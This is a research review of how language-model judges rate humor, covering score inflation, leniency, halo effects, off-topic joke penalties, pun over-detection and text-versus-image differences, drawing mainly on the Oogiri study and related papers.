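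The researchers also tried a more structured judge, which lists translation errors and deducts points from 100. Its error categories don't include a lost pun. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the professional translations averaged 57.4 and the literal ones 52.7.

These results are consistent with judges giving credit to a readable sentence without checking whether the joke works, but they don't show that readability is the cause, since nobody measured how fluent the translations were. They also suggest that models aren't simply generous, because GPT-5.1 was twice as likely as the annotators to find wordplay in a literal translation but less likely to call such a translation good.

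### Are models trained to be lenient?

Sakabe and colleagues propose that the high scores come from preference tuning, in which developers adjust a model toward the kinds of answers that people prefer. This tends to make the model cooperative and positive, so it might be less likely to give low marks. The Oogiri study didn't test this explanation.

Studies of other tasks have found something similar. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models judged feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes small models that default to "true" when asked whether a text complies with a rule, sometimes even after correctly identifying a violation in their written reasoning. It too suggests preference-based training as the cause, but says the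 question is still open.

The Oogiri judges weren't generous on every scale, as they should have been if training had made them lenient in general. This table shows how far each judge's average exceeded the human average, with all eight reply types counted equally.

| Scale | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | +1.45 | +1.48 | +1.32 |
| Relevance | +1.12 | +1.32 | +1.04 |
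| Funniness | +0.98 | +1.49 | +0.96 |
| Relatability | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.83 |
| Originality | +0.14 | +0.30 | +0.33 |
| Intellect | −0.09 | −0.47 | +0.12 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated intellect more harshly than people did. A general reluctance to give low scores can't explain this, but training might have made the models lenient about some qualities and not others.

Models can also be strict graders. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven were harsher than the human reference, and the harshest scored the essays 189 points lower on average. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the Oogiri judges, scored them 101 points lower. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and may have been generous. But on a set of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, all 11 models tested were harsher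 than the raters on average.

Leniency also depends on the instructions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models a set of difficult questions, the correct answers and another model's answers, and asked whether each answer was right. They defined leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer. More detailed instructions lowered it by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by as much as 56.1. Preference tuning may contribute to leniency, but these results show that it doesn't make every judge equally lenient.

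### What happens to a judge during training?

The most direct test of the training explanation is to compare the same model before and after tuning. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) did this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. The researchers had each copy compare 200 pairs of very short stories to see whether training made the judges favor predictable writing, which they measured by how easily another language model could guess each next word.

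Training barely increased the judges' preference for the more predictable story when they were asked which of two was better. The central estimates put the increase below one percentage point for every trained judge, though the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and order.

This is evidence against one version of the training explanation, in which tuning makes judges prefer smooth, familiar prose. It doesn't test leniency, because a judge that must choose between two stories can't give both a high score. Predictability also isn't quite the same as clarity.

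Testing leniency would require the untuned models to use a rating scale, which they may not be able to do. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared untuned models with their tuned versions on several tasks, including predicting which creative writing readers had upvoted. At the sizes it tested, the untuned models couldn't apply written criteria properly. Any difference between the two versions could therefore exist simply because tuning taught the model how to judge.

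### Could one score influence another?

Another possible cause is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of something influences the scores for its separate qualities. This could have happened with the Oogiri judges, because they returned all six scores at once. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on LLM judges, reports that these judges often confuse distinct criteria, such as fluency and relevance, and often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the instructions.

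However, a halo effect doesn't explain the clarity scores very well. It should make a reply's scores more alike, but GPT-4.1 gave the serious answers almost 4 for clarity and relevance and less than 1.5 for originality and funniness. A moderately good overall impression also couldn't easily have raised clarity to the top of the scale while funniness averaged about 2.5. Just the clarity and relevance scores could still have influenced each other, since both were very high.

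Sunkavalli tested halo in essay scoring and found no convincing evidence that it was stronger in models than in trained human raters. Scoring each quality separately roughly halved the effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate scoring to avoid halo. Nobody has reported running Sunkavalli's test on the Oogiri clarity scores.

The numbers on the scale might also affect a judge's verdict. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to score texts on a normal scale and then on a reversed one, where 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. A judge that followed the descriptions would reach the same verdict both times. When GPT-4o mini scored summaries twice on the normal scale, its scores matched 90% of the time, but they matched only 65% of the time when the scale was reversed. The drop was much smaller for some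 newer models, including GPT-5.4, for which it was about four percentage points.

The reversal affected most judges more when they rated a summary's coherence or relevance than when they checked its facts against the source. Clarity is closer to coherence and relevance, so a tendency to answer "4" could have partly driven the Oogiri judges' ratings. The reversal results show only that the numbering affects verdicts, not that models favor high numbers. Rerunning the clarity ratings with 0 as "immediately clear" would show how much of the inflation comes from the number itself.

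## Do judges notice when a joke does not fit its topic?

Model judges partly notice when a joke does not fit its topic, but they lower its funniness score very little. The Oogiri study included Unrelated replies, which had won the vote on one topic but were shown under another. People found these the least funny of the eight types of reply, below even the serious answers. But all three model judges scored them well above the serious answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them almost as high as winning jokes shown under their own topics.

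### How much does a mismatch cost?

The table compares average funniness scores for the top-voted jokes, the Unrelated replies and the serious answers. Each penalty is the difference from the top-voted jokes' average.

| | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-voted joke | 2.563 | 2.637 | 3.363 | 2.777 |
| Unrelated reply | 0.681 | 2.411 | 3.291 | 2.183 |
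| Penalty for mismatch | 1.882 | 0.226 | 0.072 | 0.594 |
| Share of people's penalty for mismatch | 100% | 12% | 4% | 32% |
| Serious answer | 0.976 | 1.404 | 1.333 | 1.331 |
| Penalty for seriousness | 1.587 | 1.233 | 2.030 | 1.446 |

With 399 replies of each type, the penalties from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are clearly above zero. Gemini's could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from about −0.04 to 0.19. Gemini gave mismatched replies almost the same average score as the Mid jokes (3.296) and a slightly higher one than the Low jokes (3.238). At least 64% of the mismatched replies must have received a 3 or a 4 for funniness. The penalties vary somewhat between text and image topics, but all three judges' penalties are far below the human penalty on both.

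People had no obvious advantage here, since they also had to recognize a mismatch without a better answer beside it.

### Do the judges just use a narrow range of scores?

A small penalty could be a side effect of score compression, in which a judge gives nearly the same score to replies that people tell apart. However, the judges can give low funniness scores, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. All three scored the serious answers 1.2 to 2.0 points below the top-voted jokes, and Gemini marked them down more than people did.

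Dividing each judge's penalty for a mismatch by its penalty for seriousness removes the effect of a generally narrow range of scores. This ratio was 1.19 for people, 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.18 for GPT-4.1 and 0.04 for Gemini.

Compression may still partly explain the results if it applies only to replies that read like jokes. GPT-4.1's gap between High and Low jokes was 13% of the human gap, almost the same as its 12% for mismatches. Its scores resemble those of a judge that checks whether a reply is a joke and then gives every joke roughly the same mark. This description fits the other two models less well. Claude responded more to mismatches than to ordinary differences in quality, where its gap was 19% of the human one. Gemini responded less to mismatches (4%) than to quality (9%).

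### Noticing a mismatch without penalizing it

The judges' relevance scores show that they noticed some difference between the top-voted jokes and the Unrelated replies. The next table gives the change in each average score between the two groups.

| Scale | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | −2.11 | −1.10 | −0.73 | −1.29 |
| Clarity | −2.13 | −0.72 | −0.67 | −1.15 |
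| Relatability | −1.89 | −0.53 | −0.48 | −0.82 |
| Intellect | −1.01 | −0.13 | +0.41 | −0.21 |
| Originality | −0.25 | +0.31 | +0.56 | −0.05 |
| Funniness | −1.88 | −0.23 | −0.07 | −0.59 |

Part of the problem is that the judges missed much of the mismatch. People gave the mismatched replies an average relevance score of 0.935, while GPT-4.1 gave them 2.624, Claude 2.464 and Gemini 3.201. A 2 on the scale means somewhat relevant, and at least 60% of Gemini's scores must have been above 2.

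A lower relevance score also had little effect on the models' funniness scores. For each point of relevance that the mismatched replies lost, people took off 0.89 points of funniness, Claude 0.46, GPT-4.1 0.21 and Gemini 0.10. If GPT-4.1 had kept its own relevance scores but penalized at the human rate, its funniness penalty would have been about 0.98 instead of 0.23. Claude's would have been 1.15 and Gemini's 0.65. This calculation is rough because relevance wasn't the only quality that changed, but it suggests that noticing mismatches poorly and penalizing them weakly both matter.

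Some mismatched replies happened to suit their new topic better than others, and the judges partly detected this. Among the Unrelated replies alone, the judges' relevance scores had rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.32 with people's. Judges might reach some of that agreement by looking only at the reply, since a vague line suits more topics than a specific one. For these replies, Gemini's scores agreed somewhat with people's on relevance (0.299) but not on funniness (−0.035).

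Claude's relevance scores for these replies were unusually spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.556, compared with 1.41 for scores spread evenly from 0 to 4. Claude apparently gave many very low scores and many very high ones.

The instructions may have made the judges' weak penalties for off-topic jokes even weaker. Sakabe and colleagues' definition of funniness for the human raters includes "integrating all dimensions and factors", which implies that relevance should count. They report giving the judges the same instructions, but the printed version for the judges describes the funniness scale only as running from "not funny at all" to "very funny". A judge could reasonably take that to mean rating the line apart from its topic. Adding a sentence that a reply must work as an answer to its topic would be an easy way to test this.

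### Ignoring the topic or inventing a link

One topic in the Oogiri study asks players to tear up a coupon and say one line. The winning reply was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" The coupon is presumably for the customer's next visit, which makes it a tactless gift from a funeral director.

Suppose the same line appeared under "A taxi driver who has awakened". A judge might give it a high score for at least three reasons. It could ignore the taxi driver and rate the reply as a decent line about funerals. It could invent a link, such as the driver having awakened to a power to sense which passengers are about to die. Or it could find no link and count that as absurd humor.

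Sakabe and colleagues lean toward the first account. They describe Gemini's "context-negligence", by which they mean ignoring the topic and favoring novelty in the reply alone. But they also suggest that judges see potential relevance and funniness in inadequate replies, which is closer to inventing a link.

The topic must have affected the judges' scores on most of the scales. The Unrelated replies and the top-voted jokes were both contest winners, so they should be similar as pieces of writing, and a judge that ignored the topic should score them about the same. But every judge gave the two groups different scores for relevance, clarity and relatability. The exception is Gemini's funniness scores, which are consistent with Gemini ignoring the topic when deciding what is funny.

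GPT-4.1 and Gemini also rated the mismatched replies as more original than the winners shown with their own topics. This fits the absurd-humor account, because a line about funerals is surprising from a taxi driver. Gemini's higher intellect scores are harder to explain. It gave the mismatched replies an average of 1.596, its highest for any type of reply, while people gave them their lowest. Perhaps Gemini treated an unclear connection to the topic as a clever one, or worked out a far-fetched connection and gave the reply credit for it. The instructions didn't allow the models to explain their scores, so we can't tell.

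Some Unrelated replies may have scored high because they are funny even without their original topic. Each had already won a vote. The funeral director's line, for example, makes sense to anyone who knows what funeral directors do, and a judge could imagine a suitable scene around it. However, judges that were good at recognizing strong lines should also have separated High jokes from Low ones, and they barely did. Standalone appeal therefore probably explains only some of the high scores.

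### Finding puns that aren't there

Research on puns offers more direct evidence that models invent links. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) ruined 200 English puns in four ways each. For example, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" plays on "drag on", and the altered versions replaced "dragon" with "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" and "tick". They also included 100 randomly generated sentences as a control.

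Seven models judged whether each text contained a pun. GPT-4o did best overall but still found a pun in 67% of the versions with a sound-alike phrase such as "brag gone". It did best on versions like "prolong", getting 41% wrong. The models correctly rejected about 80% or more of the random sentences, so they were mostly misled by sentences built like puns.

When a model answered yes, it also had to name the two words or meanings involved. Five native English speakers examined 80 faulty answers from each of three models. In 66 of GPT-4o's answers, 49 of Llama 3.3's and 50 of DeepSeek-R1's, at least one proposed meaning had no support in the sentence. Many answers also paired words that don't sound or look enough alike to make a pun. The models were reporting jokes that weren't there and explaining them in ways the text didn't support.

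Models made similar mistakes with common joke formats. One test used 1,200 sentences, half of them puns, built on six familiar patterns. "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, but it stops being one when "a joke" is replaced with "chaotic." DeepSeek-R1 found 98% of the puns, but about 30% of the sentences it called puns weren't.

The Oogiri scores have a similar pattern. The judges marked down serious answers, which don't read like jokes, but gave good scores to jokes that had nothing to do with the topic. Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that models may be "fixing" a ruined pun as they read it, restoring the word that ought to be there. An Oogiri judge might similarly imagine the kind of topic that a reply was written for.

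The comparison has limits. None of the seven models was an Oogiri judge, and all are now old. Many of the original puns are easy to find online, so a model may recognize "dragon" behind "brag gone" from memory. That is less likely with a random pairing of topic and reply. The models were also looking for puns, not rating humor. In Cardiff University's *Why the long interface?* (2025), a co-author says that models shown a pun-like sentence "insist it's funny", but the experiment didn't ask them whether the sentences were funny.

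The wording of a request can also make a model more likely to find a joke. *Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses* (2026) found that open models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, tend to reinforce the assumptions in a question. Gemini did this especially clearly in Ermakova and colleagues' example, when it explained why a sentence was a pun and then why it wasn't. The Oogiri instructions present every reply as "the answer to the Oogiri topic", which implies that the reply fits the topic. This wording can't be the whole explanation, since the serious answers were described the same way and the judges still found them unfunny. But a judge may accept the implied link more readily when the reply sounds like a joke.

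### How could an experiment tell them apart?

The Oogiri study includes jokes that fit their topics, jokes that don't, and serious answers that do. Adding serious answers borrowed from other topics would allow a very useful comparison. These would have little appeal as jokes on their own, so a high score would have to come from the mismatch or from a link the judge had invented.

| Test | Judge ignores the topic | Judge invents a link | Judge rewards any mismatch |
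|---|---|---|---|
| Move a serious answer to another topic | Funniness stays the same | Funniness rises where a link is easy to imagine | Funniness rises for most topics |
| Show one joke under several wrong topics | Scores stay the same | Scores vary with the topic | Scores are high for all of them |
| Ask what connects the reply to its topic | No specific connection | A specific but unconvincing connection | An appeal to randomness or absurdity |

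The last test is the least reliable because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its score. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. In the pun experiments, making models name the words involved raised the share of their "yes" answers that were correct by 9.8 percentage points on sentences with familiar patterns. It would be better to collect the scores first and the explanations separately, then have people check whether the explanations make sense.

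Another useful experiment would be to show the judge a reply with its real topic and several wrong ones, and ask which topic the reply belongs to. Crowd workers tested by Murakami and colleagues did a similar task and chose the reply that belonged 95% of the time. If a model also did well but still gave mismatched replies high funniness scores, that would show it can detect a mismatch but doesn't penalize it enough.

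Researchers could test part of this without new ratings by using the public Oogiri data to check whether Claude found mismatched replies funnier when it also scored them as highly relevant. A strong relationship would suggest that Claude invents links between the reply and the topic rather than ignoring the topic, although a good general impression of a reply could raise both scores.

### Do judges value originality over relatability?

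Sakabe and colleagues connect the high scores for Unrelated replies to a difference noted earlier. People's funniness ratings most closely track how relatable a joke is (Empathy in the paper), while the judges' ratings most closely track how original it is (Novelty). A mismatched joke is original but hard to relate to, so a judge that scored mainly on originality would rate it higher than people do.

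For example, on the coupon topic, people gave the funeral director's line 3.00 for relatability and 2.00 for funniness. GPT-4.1's own joke, "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?", got 1.25 and 0.75. Most people can imagine the awkwardness of a funeral director hoping to see them again, but the idea of a torn coupon losing its calories is puzzling.

These correlations don't prove that originality causes a judge to find a joke funny. Recognizing a reply as a joke could raise both scores, and so could a halo effect. Including both serious answers and Unrelated replies also pushes the judges' results toward originality and people's toward relatability. The judges disliked the serious answers, which were unoriginal but fairly relatable, while people most disliked the Unrelated replies, which were original but hard to relate to.

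The published averages show how large this effect could be. The table shows how average funniness correlates with the averages for the other two qualities, with and without the type that matters most.

| Ratings | Reply types | Correlation with originality | Correlation with relatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | All eight | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| People | Without Unrelated replies | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | All eight | 0.90 | 0.25 |
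| GPT-4.1 | Without serious answers | 0.03 | 0.96 |

Removing one type reverses the order in both cases. Claude's averages show the same pattern as GPT-4.1's. Without the serious answers, they correlate at 0.99 with relatability and 0.58 with originality. Gemini's funniness averages for the remaining seven types are too close together to be informative.

The claim that model judges rate novelty highly while people rate empathy highly needs to be checked with the two control types left out. It may partly restate the finding that people penalize mismatches and judges don't. If so, it can't also explain that finding. Seven or eight averages can't replace the ratings of individual replies, though, and judges may well rate more original jokes higher among jokes of the same type.

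### Can we predict a model's choice without the setup?

In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach and colleagues compared the models' choices with the players'. They also tested how well they could predict a model's choice of white card without using the black card, which supplies the setup.

The players took part for fun, in rounds dating from November 2023 to April 2025. The researchers kept only rounds that took between 10 and 120 seconds, to exclude careless clicks and players who had stopped paying attention. They told the models that profanity and political incorrectness were acceptable and asked them to pick the funniest card without explaining their choice. If the black card had two blanks, the model filled only one. Gemini 3 Flash failed to choose in 280 cases, probably because of content filters. The researchers excluded any round in which a model hadn't answered.

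Another language model, Mixtral, sorted the white cards into 15 subjects, and a card could have more than one. Cards about bodies made up 31% to 40% of the choices by Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, compared with 21% of the players' choices. Sexual cards made up 29% to 38% of those four models' choices and 24% of the players', but only 15% of GPT-5.2's. Political and social subjects accounted for 14% of the players' choices but no more than 8% of any model's.

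Fettach and colleagues then built a simple statistical imitation of each model. It gave every subject and every position in the list a weight, added up the weights for each card, and turned the totals into probabilities:

probability of choosing card k = exp(total for k) / sum of exp(total) over all ten cards.

They fitted the weights on 80% of the rounds and tried to predict each model's choices in the other 20%. The table compares the accuracy of these predictions with the highest accuracy possible from position alone, which follows from how unevenly each model's choices were spread over the ten positions. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

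| Model | Always guessing its favorite position (at most) | Using position and subject |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 18% | 36.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 17.1% |

The imitation was right in more than a third of rounds for Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini, without any information about the setup. Position alone could explain much of DeepSeek's result, but it falls well short of accounting for any of the three figures, so these models must also have had fairly stable preferences for certain subjects. Claude was less predictable, and GPT-5.2's choices hardly followed the subject labels.

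Fettach and colleagues treat each model's consistency after a reshuffle as an upper limit on these predictions. It isn't a strict upper limit, because a model that always chose the third card would look inconsistent whenever the cards moved but would be perfectly predictable from position. We therefore can't use the comparison to determine how much of a model's behavior remains unexplained.

A model whose choices can be predicted without the setup may still have taken the setup into account. A card about bodily fluids may be funny after many black cards, so a model could read each setup carefully and still choose that card often. White cards have to work with hundreds of different black cards, so fitting the setup is easier here than in Oogiri.

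The human data supports the same conclusion. The popularity rule that matched 19.1% of players' choices does not use the black card, and a more elaborate predictor that also used the black card's text matched only 19.8%. Players presumably read the black card before choosing, but these methods barely detected its influence.

Three of the models were considerably more predictable than the players, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. Each imitation describes a single model, while the human figure covers many people with different tastes. The human records also omit the order of the cards, so they can't show whether players tended to pick the first or last one.

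A better test would keep the same ten white cards in the same order and change only the black card. A model that often switched to a different punchline would be responding to the setup. If it kept the same punchline much more often than people did, that would be good evidence that it neglects context.

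## Does it matter whether the topic is text or an image?

For jokes, the type of topic clearly affected the scores of only one of the three Oogiri judges. Claude Sonnet 4 gave top-voted jokes lower funniness scores on image topics than on text topics, while people did the opposite. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them about the same on both. Sakabe and colleagues attribute a different bias to each model, but Gemini's scores were tied, and the text and image topics had different jokes.

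### Which scores changed?

The table shows how much each average funniness score changed from text topics to image topics. A positive number means replies to images scored higher.

| Reply type | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | +0.207 | +0.043 | +0.097 | −0.337 |
| Mid | +0.184 | −0.032 | +0.052 | −0.413 |
| Low | +0.232 | +0.103 | +0.116 | −0.168 |
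| Unrelated | +0.271 | +0.193 | −0.059 | +0.387 |
| Serious answer by GPT-4.1 | −0.216 | −0.895 | −1.156 | −0.991 |
| Joke by GPT-4.1 | +0.067 | −0.001 | −0.024 | −0.161 |
| Joke by Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.168 | −0.126 | +0.022 | −0.296 |
| Joke by Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.096 | +0.099 | +0.031 | −0.221 |

Each average covers about 200 replies, so a change of less than about 0.15 in the scores for human jokes could be chance. For the top-voted jokes, GPT-4.1 and Gemini raised their scores less than people did, but that gap could also be chance. Claude's score fell by 0.337 while the human score rose by 0.207, a difference far too large to be chance.

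Claude scored replies to text topics higher than replies to images for every type except Unrelated replies, which it scored 0.387 higher on images. A simple preference for text humor would not explain that exception. People also found Claude's own jokes slightly funnier on text topics, so Claude disagrees with them only in part when it gives its own jokes about images a lower score.

Claude may favor text jokes because it finds them cleverer. Its intellect and funniness scores were both lower on images than on text for seven of the eight types, and both higher for the Unrelated replies. For top-voted jokes, Claude's intellect score was 0.382 lower on images and people's was 0.333 lower, but people still found the image jokes funnier. Sakabe and colleagues report that Claude's funniness scores closely tracked its intellect scores, unlike those of the other two models. However, a halo effect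 could also explain this link.

Scores for serious answers change the most. All three judges found them about one point less funny on images than on text, while people found them 0.216 points less funny. A serious answer to an image is probably a plain description, which is less likely to come across as deadpan.

The serious answers can distort an overall comparison. Across all eight types, GPT-4.1 scored text 0.077 higher than images on average, and Gemini scored it 0.115 higher. Without the serious answers, both models scored images slightly higher, GPT-4.1 by 0.040 and Gemini by 0.034.

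### Is context neglect worse on text?

Gemini's average score for Unrelated replies on text topics was 3.320, compared with 3.315 for top-voted jokes. Sakabe and colleagues conclude that Gemini neglects context even more on text than on images.

Gemini scored 200 text replies of each type. The Unrelated replies received 664 points in total and the top-voted jokes 663, so their averages were almost identical.

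The standard error measures how much a difference typically varies by chance. Using the published standard deviations and treating the two groups as independent, it is

√(0.960²/200 + 0.774²/200) ≈ 0.09.

The gap of 0.005 is tiny beside this. Gemini failed to penalize the mismatches, but the data doesn't show that it preferred them.

The next table gives the penalty for a mismatch on each kind of topic.

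| Rater | Text: top-voted | Text: Unrelated | Text: penalty | Image: top-voted | Image: Unrelated | Image: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.460 | 0.546 | 1.914 | 2.667 | 0.817 | 1.850 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.615 | 2.315 | 0.300 | 2.658 | 2.508 | 0.150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.315 | 3.320 | −0.005 | 3.412 | 3.261 | 0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.945 | 1.990 | 0.955 | 2.608 | 2.377 | 0.231 |

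Only Gemini had a smaller penalty on text than on images, and that difference could be chance. GPT-4.1's penalty was smaller on images, but that difference was also within the margin of error. Claude's penalty was clearly smaller on images, at 0.231 compared with 0.955 on text.

When a joke didn't fit a text topic, Claude penalized it about half as much as humans did, easily the best result of the three judges. When the topic was an image, all three penalized the mismatch only 8% to 12% as much as humans did. Claude's advantage in noticing mismatched jokes therefore came almost entirely from text.

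The relevance scores suggest why. Claude gave Unrelated replies an average relevance score of 2.055 on text and 2.874 on images, while people gave them 0.895 and 0.975. People thought the mismatched captions fit their pictures only slightly better than the mismatched text replies fit their topics, but Claude found many more connections with the pictures. It may have interpreted the pictures loosely or misread some of them.

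Claude's relevance scores for the serious answers also fit the misreading explanation. They fell from 3.800 on text to 2.955 on images, while people's and GPT-4.1's rose. If these answers plainly described the pictures, a judge that read the pictures correctly should have found them relevant. But Claude may have marked them down for not being jokes, and its relevance scores for top-voted jokes fell only slightly more than people's did. Misreading plausibly explains part of Claude's results.

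### Different topics came with different jokes

A comparison between text and image topics is also a comparison between two collections of jokes. After filtering, the Oogiri researchers could choose from these topics:

| Website | Text topics | Image topics |
|---|---|---|
| Bokete | 313 | 1,016 |
| Oogiri-Chaya | 425 | 126 |

Bokete supplied 89% of the eligible image topics but only 42% of the text topics. The sites have different players and voting rules, and Sakabe and colleagues don't report how many topics of each kind they selected from each site. They also used GPT-4.1 to transcribe images that contained only text, then counted those as text topics.

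An even split between the sites wouldn't solve the problem. To get 100 image topics from each, the researchers would have needed 79% of Oogiri-Chaya's available topics but only 10% of Bokete's. They favored topics with popular winners, so the Bokete captions would have been selected much more strictly.

Sakabe and colleagues suggest that people found the image jokes funnier because pictures provide richer context. But people also rated Unrelated replies funnier on images, by at least as much as top-voted jokes, and richer context shouldn't help a caption written for something else. Perhaps the captions shown with images were better lines, or made more sense on their own.

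Claude could be treating images differently for a similar reason. The human ratings partly control for this, because people rated the same jokes and their scores for the top-voted ones moved in the opposite direction. But a judge that gives low scores to a particular style of joke would also appear to penalize images if that style was common in picture captions.

### One cartoon, shown and described

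A better experiment would keep the jokes the same and change only the form of the topic. Researchers could ask a model to rate several captions alongside a cartoon, then rate them again with a written description in place of the cartoon. Some captions should belong to the cartoon and others should come from elsewhere. People would need to rate both versions too, since a description might spoil a joke or point out a detail that viewers would miss.

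Claude could score the same captions once with the picture and once with a written description of it. Higher scores with the description would be good evidence that Claude prefers text to images. If the scores stayed the same, the difference in Oogiri probably came from the jokes. If Claude penalized mismatched captions less when it saw the picture, that would suggest a problem with images specifically. No published study appears to have made this comparison for funniness ratings.

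*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) comes close to testing whether it matters if the topic is text or an image, using 704 *New Yorker* cartoons. In one task, a model had to pick a cartoon's caption from five options, four of which were finalists from other contests. In another, it chose the more highly rated of two captions for the same cartoon. The researchers gave T5-11B, a language model, descriptions of the cartoons produced either by people or by a computer-vision model.

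| What T5-11B received | Finding the caption that belongs | Choosing the crowd's favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 19.4% | 59.4% |
| Captions and machine descriptions | 51.8% | 60.3% |
| Captions and human descriptions | 70.8% | 62.3% |
| Guessing | 20% | 50% |

Better descriptions of the cartoon raised accuracy by 19 points when the model had to find the caption that belonged to it, but by only 2 points when the model had to choose the crowd's favorite. On the second task, T5-11B did almost as well with no information about the cartoon. A good score for choosing between captions therefore doesn't prove that a model has used the picture. People who saw the cartoons matched the crowd's choice 83.7% of the time, so the models still had much room to improve.

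These are old models, and the test measured accuracy, not how funny a model rated each caption. The human-written descriptions also explained what was unusual about each scene. Jokes often depend on noticing that, so the descriptions may have helped the model more than the picture would. Vural and colleagues also tested both pictures and descriptions, but with different models for each, so their results can't isolate the effect of the format.

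The descriptions in such an experiment would need careful checking. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 89 of 379 cartoon descriptions written by GPT-4o, or 23.5%. GPT-4o described one cartoon as a turtle facing a snake, but the cartoon showed two snakes, one with an animal's tail sticking out of its mouth. A caption about a large lunch would make no sense with GPT-4o's description. Correcting the errors raised GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the crowd's preferred caption from 70% to 73%.

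### Errors look smaller in text

In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a matched comparison of text and images, using ordinary image descriptions. They wrote four faulty Chinese descriptions for each of eight images. Every fault was a change to one character, such as making a yellow shirt purple or a man a woman. Twenty-five university students and two models that accept images, GPT-4o and Doubao, rated each description from 0 to 100 against the picture and, separately, against a correct written description.

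GPT-4o scored the same mistakes 28 to 34 points higher, depending on the type of error, when it compared them with a written description rather than an image. Doubao scored them 19 to 35 points higher. People's average scores changed by no more than about 6 points.

The instructions may explain part of this effect. With text, the models had to consider how similar in meaning the two descriptions were, while with pictures they only had to rate overall quality. The faulty and correct sentences were also nearly identical, which could make the error look minor. Neither problem would arise in the same way with a caption, because a good caption doesn't repeat the description of its cartoon.

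Text did improve how the models ranked errors. When GPT-4o used the written descriptions, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.667 with those of people looking at the pictures. The correlation was only 0.506 when GPT-4o looked at the pictures too. Doubao's correlations were 0.745 with text and 0.544 with pictures. A judge can therefore rank errors better while scoring all of them too generously, although 32 descriptions are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

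Models often answer questions differently when the format changes. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) gave models the same questions as text, as an image, or as a mixture of both. Depending on the model, answers were consistent between formats 6.6% to 90.7% of the time, and almost all the models were more accurate with text. The paper tested question answering, so it doesn't show whether models would rate a joke as funnier in one format.

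### What happens when the picture is wrong?

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested whether judges use all the information they receive. They gave 26 models a question, an image and an answer, and asked for written feedback and a score from 1 to 10. Then they changed the question or the image, kept the answer the same, and asked again. The test uses 1,804 examples, about 200 for each of nine changes.

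The first five changes remove or contradict information needed to judge the answer, so the score should fall. The other four should not affect it. In the table, 1 is always the ideal result. The averages include two separate results for each of four models, which the researchers tested with and without extended reasoning.

| Change | Correct response | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the image with a black one | Lower the score | 0.287 |
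| Remove the question | Lower the score | 0.317 |
| Remove both | Lower the score | 0.547 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | Lower the score | 0.976 |
| Swap in an unrelated image | Lower the score | 0.516 |
| Add a detailed description of the image | Keep the score | 0.856 |
| Add an irrelevant image to a text-only question | Keep the score | 0.905 |
| Rotate, recolor or otherwise alter the image | Keep the score | 0.835 |
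| Print the question or a keyword on the image | Keep the score | 0.874 |

For the first five changes, the researchers use a measure called Bias-Deviation (BD), which is the share of the possible drop in score that a judge actually makes. If y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change, then

BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), for answers with y above 1.

The lowest score is 1, so a score of y can drop by at most y − 1. Here is an invented example with three answers, each shown first with its own image and then with the wrong one.

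| Answer | Original score (y) | Score with wrong image (ŷ) | Share of possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 0/6 = 0 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The average is 0.25. Answer C counts as zero because its score rose. Counting increases as zero means a judge whose scores vary randomly will have a BD above zero even if it never detects the wrong image, so very low values may reflect no sensitivity at all.

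For the last four changes, the measure is 1 minus the ratio of the size of the score change to the largest change possible in either direction. A judge that moved from 9 to 8 would get 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Some of the shortfall from 1 is probably random, since most judges' scores also varied when they saw the same material again.

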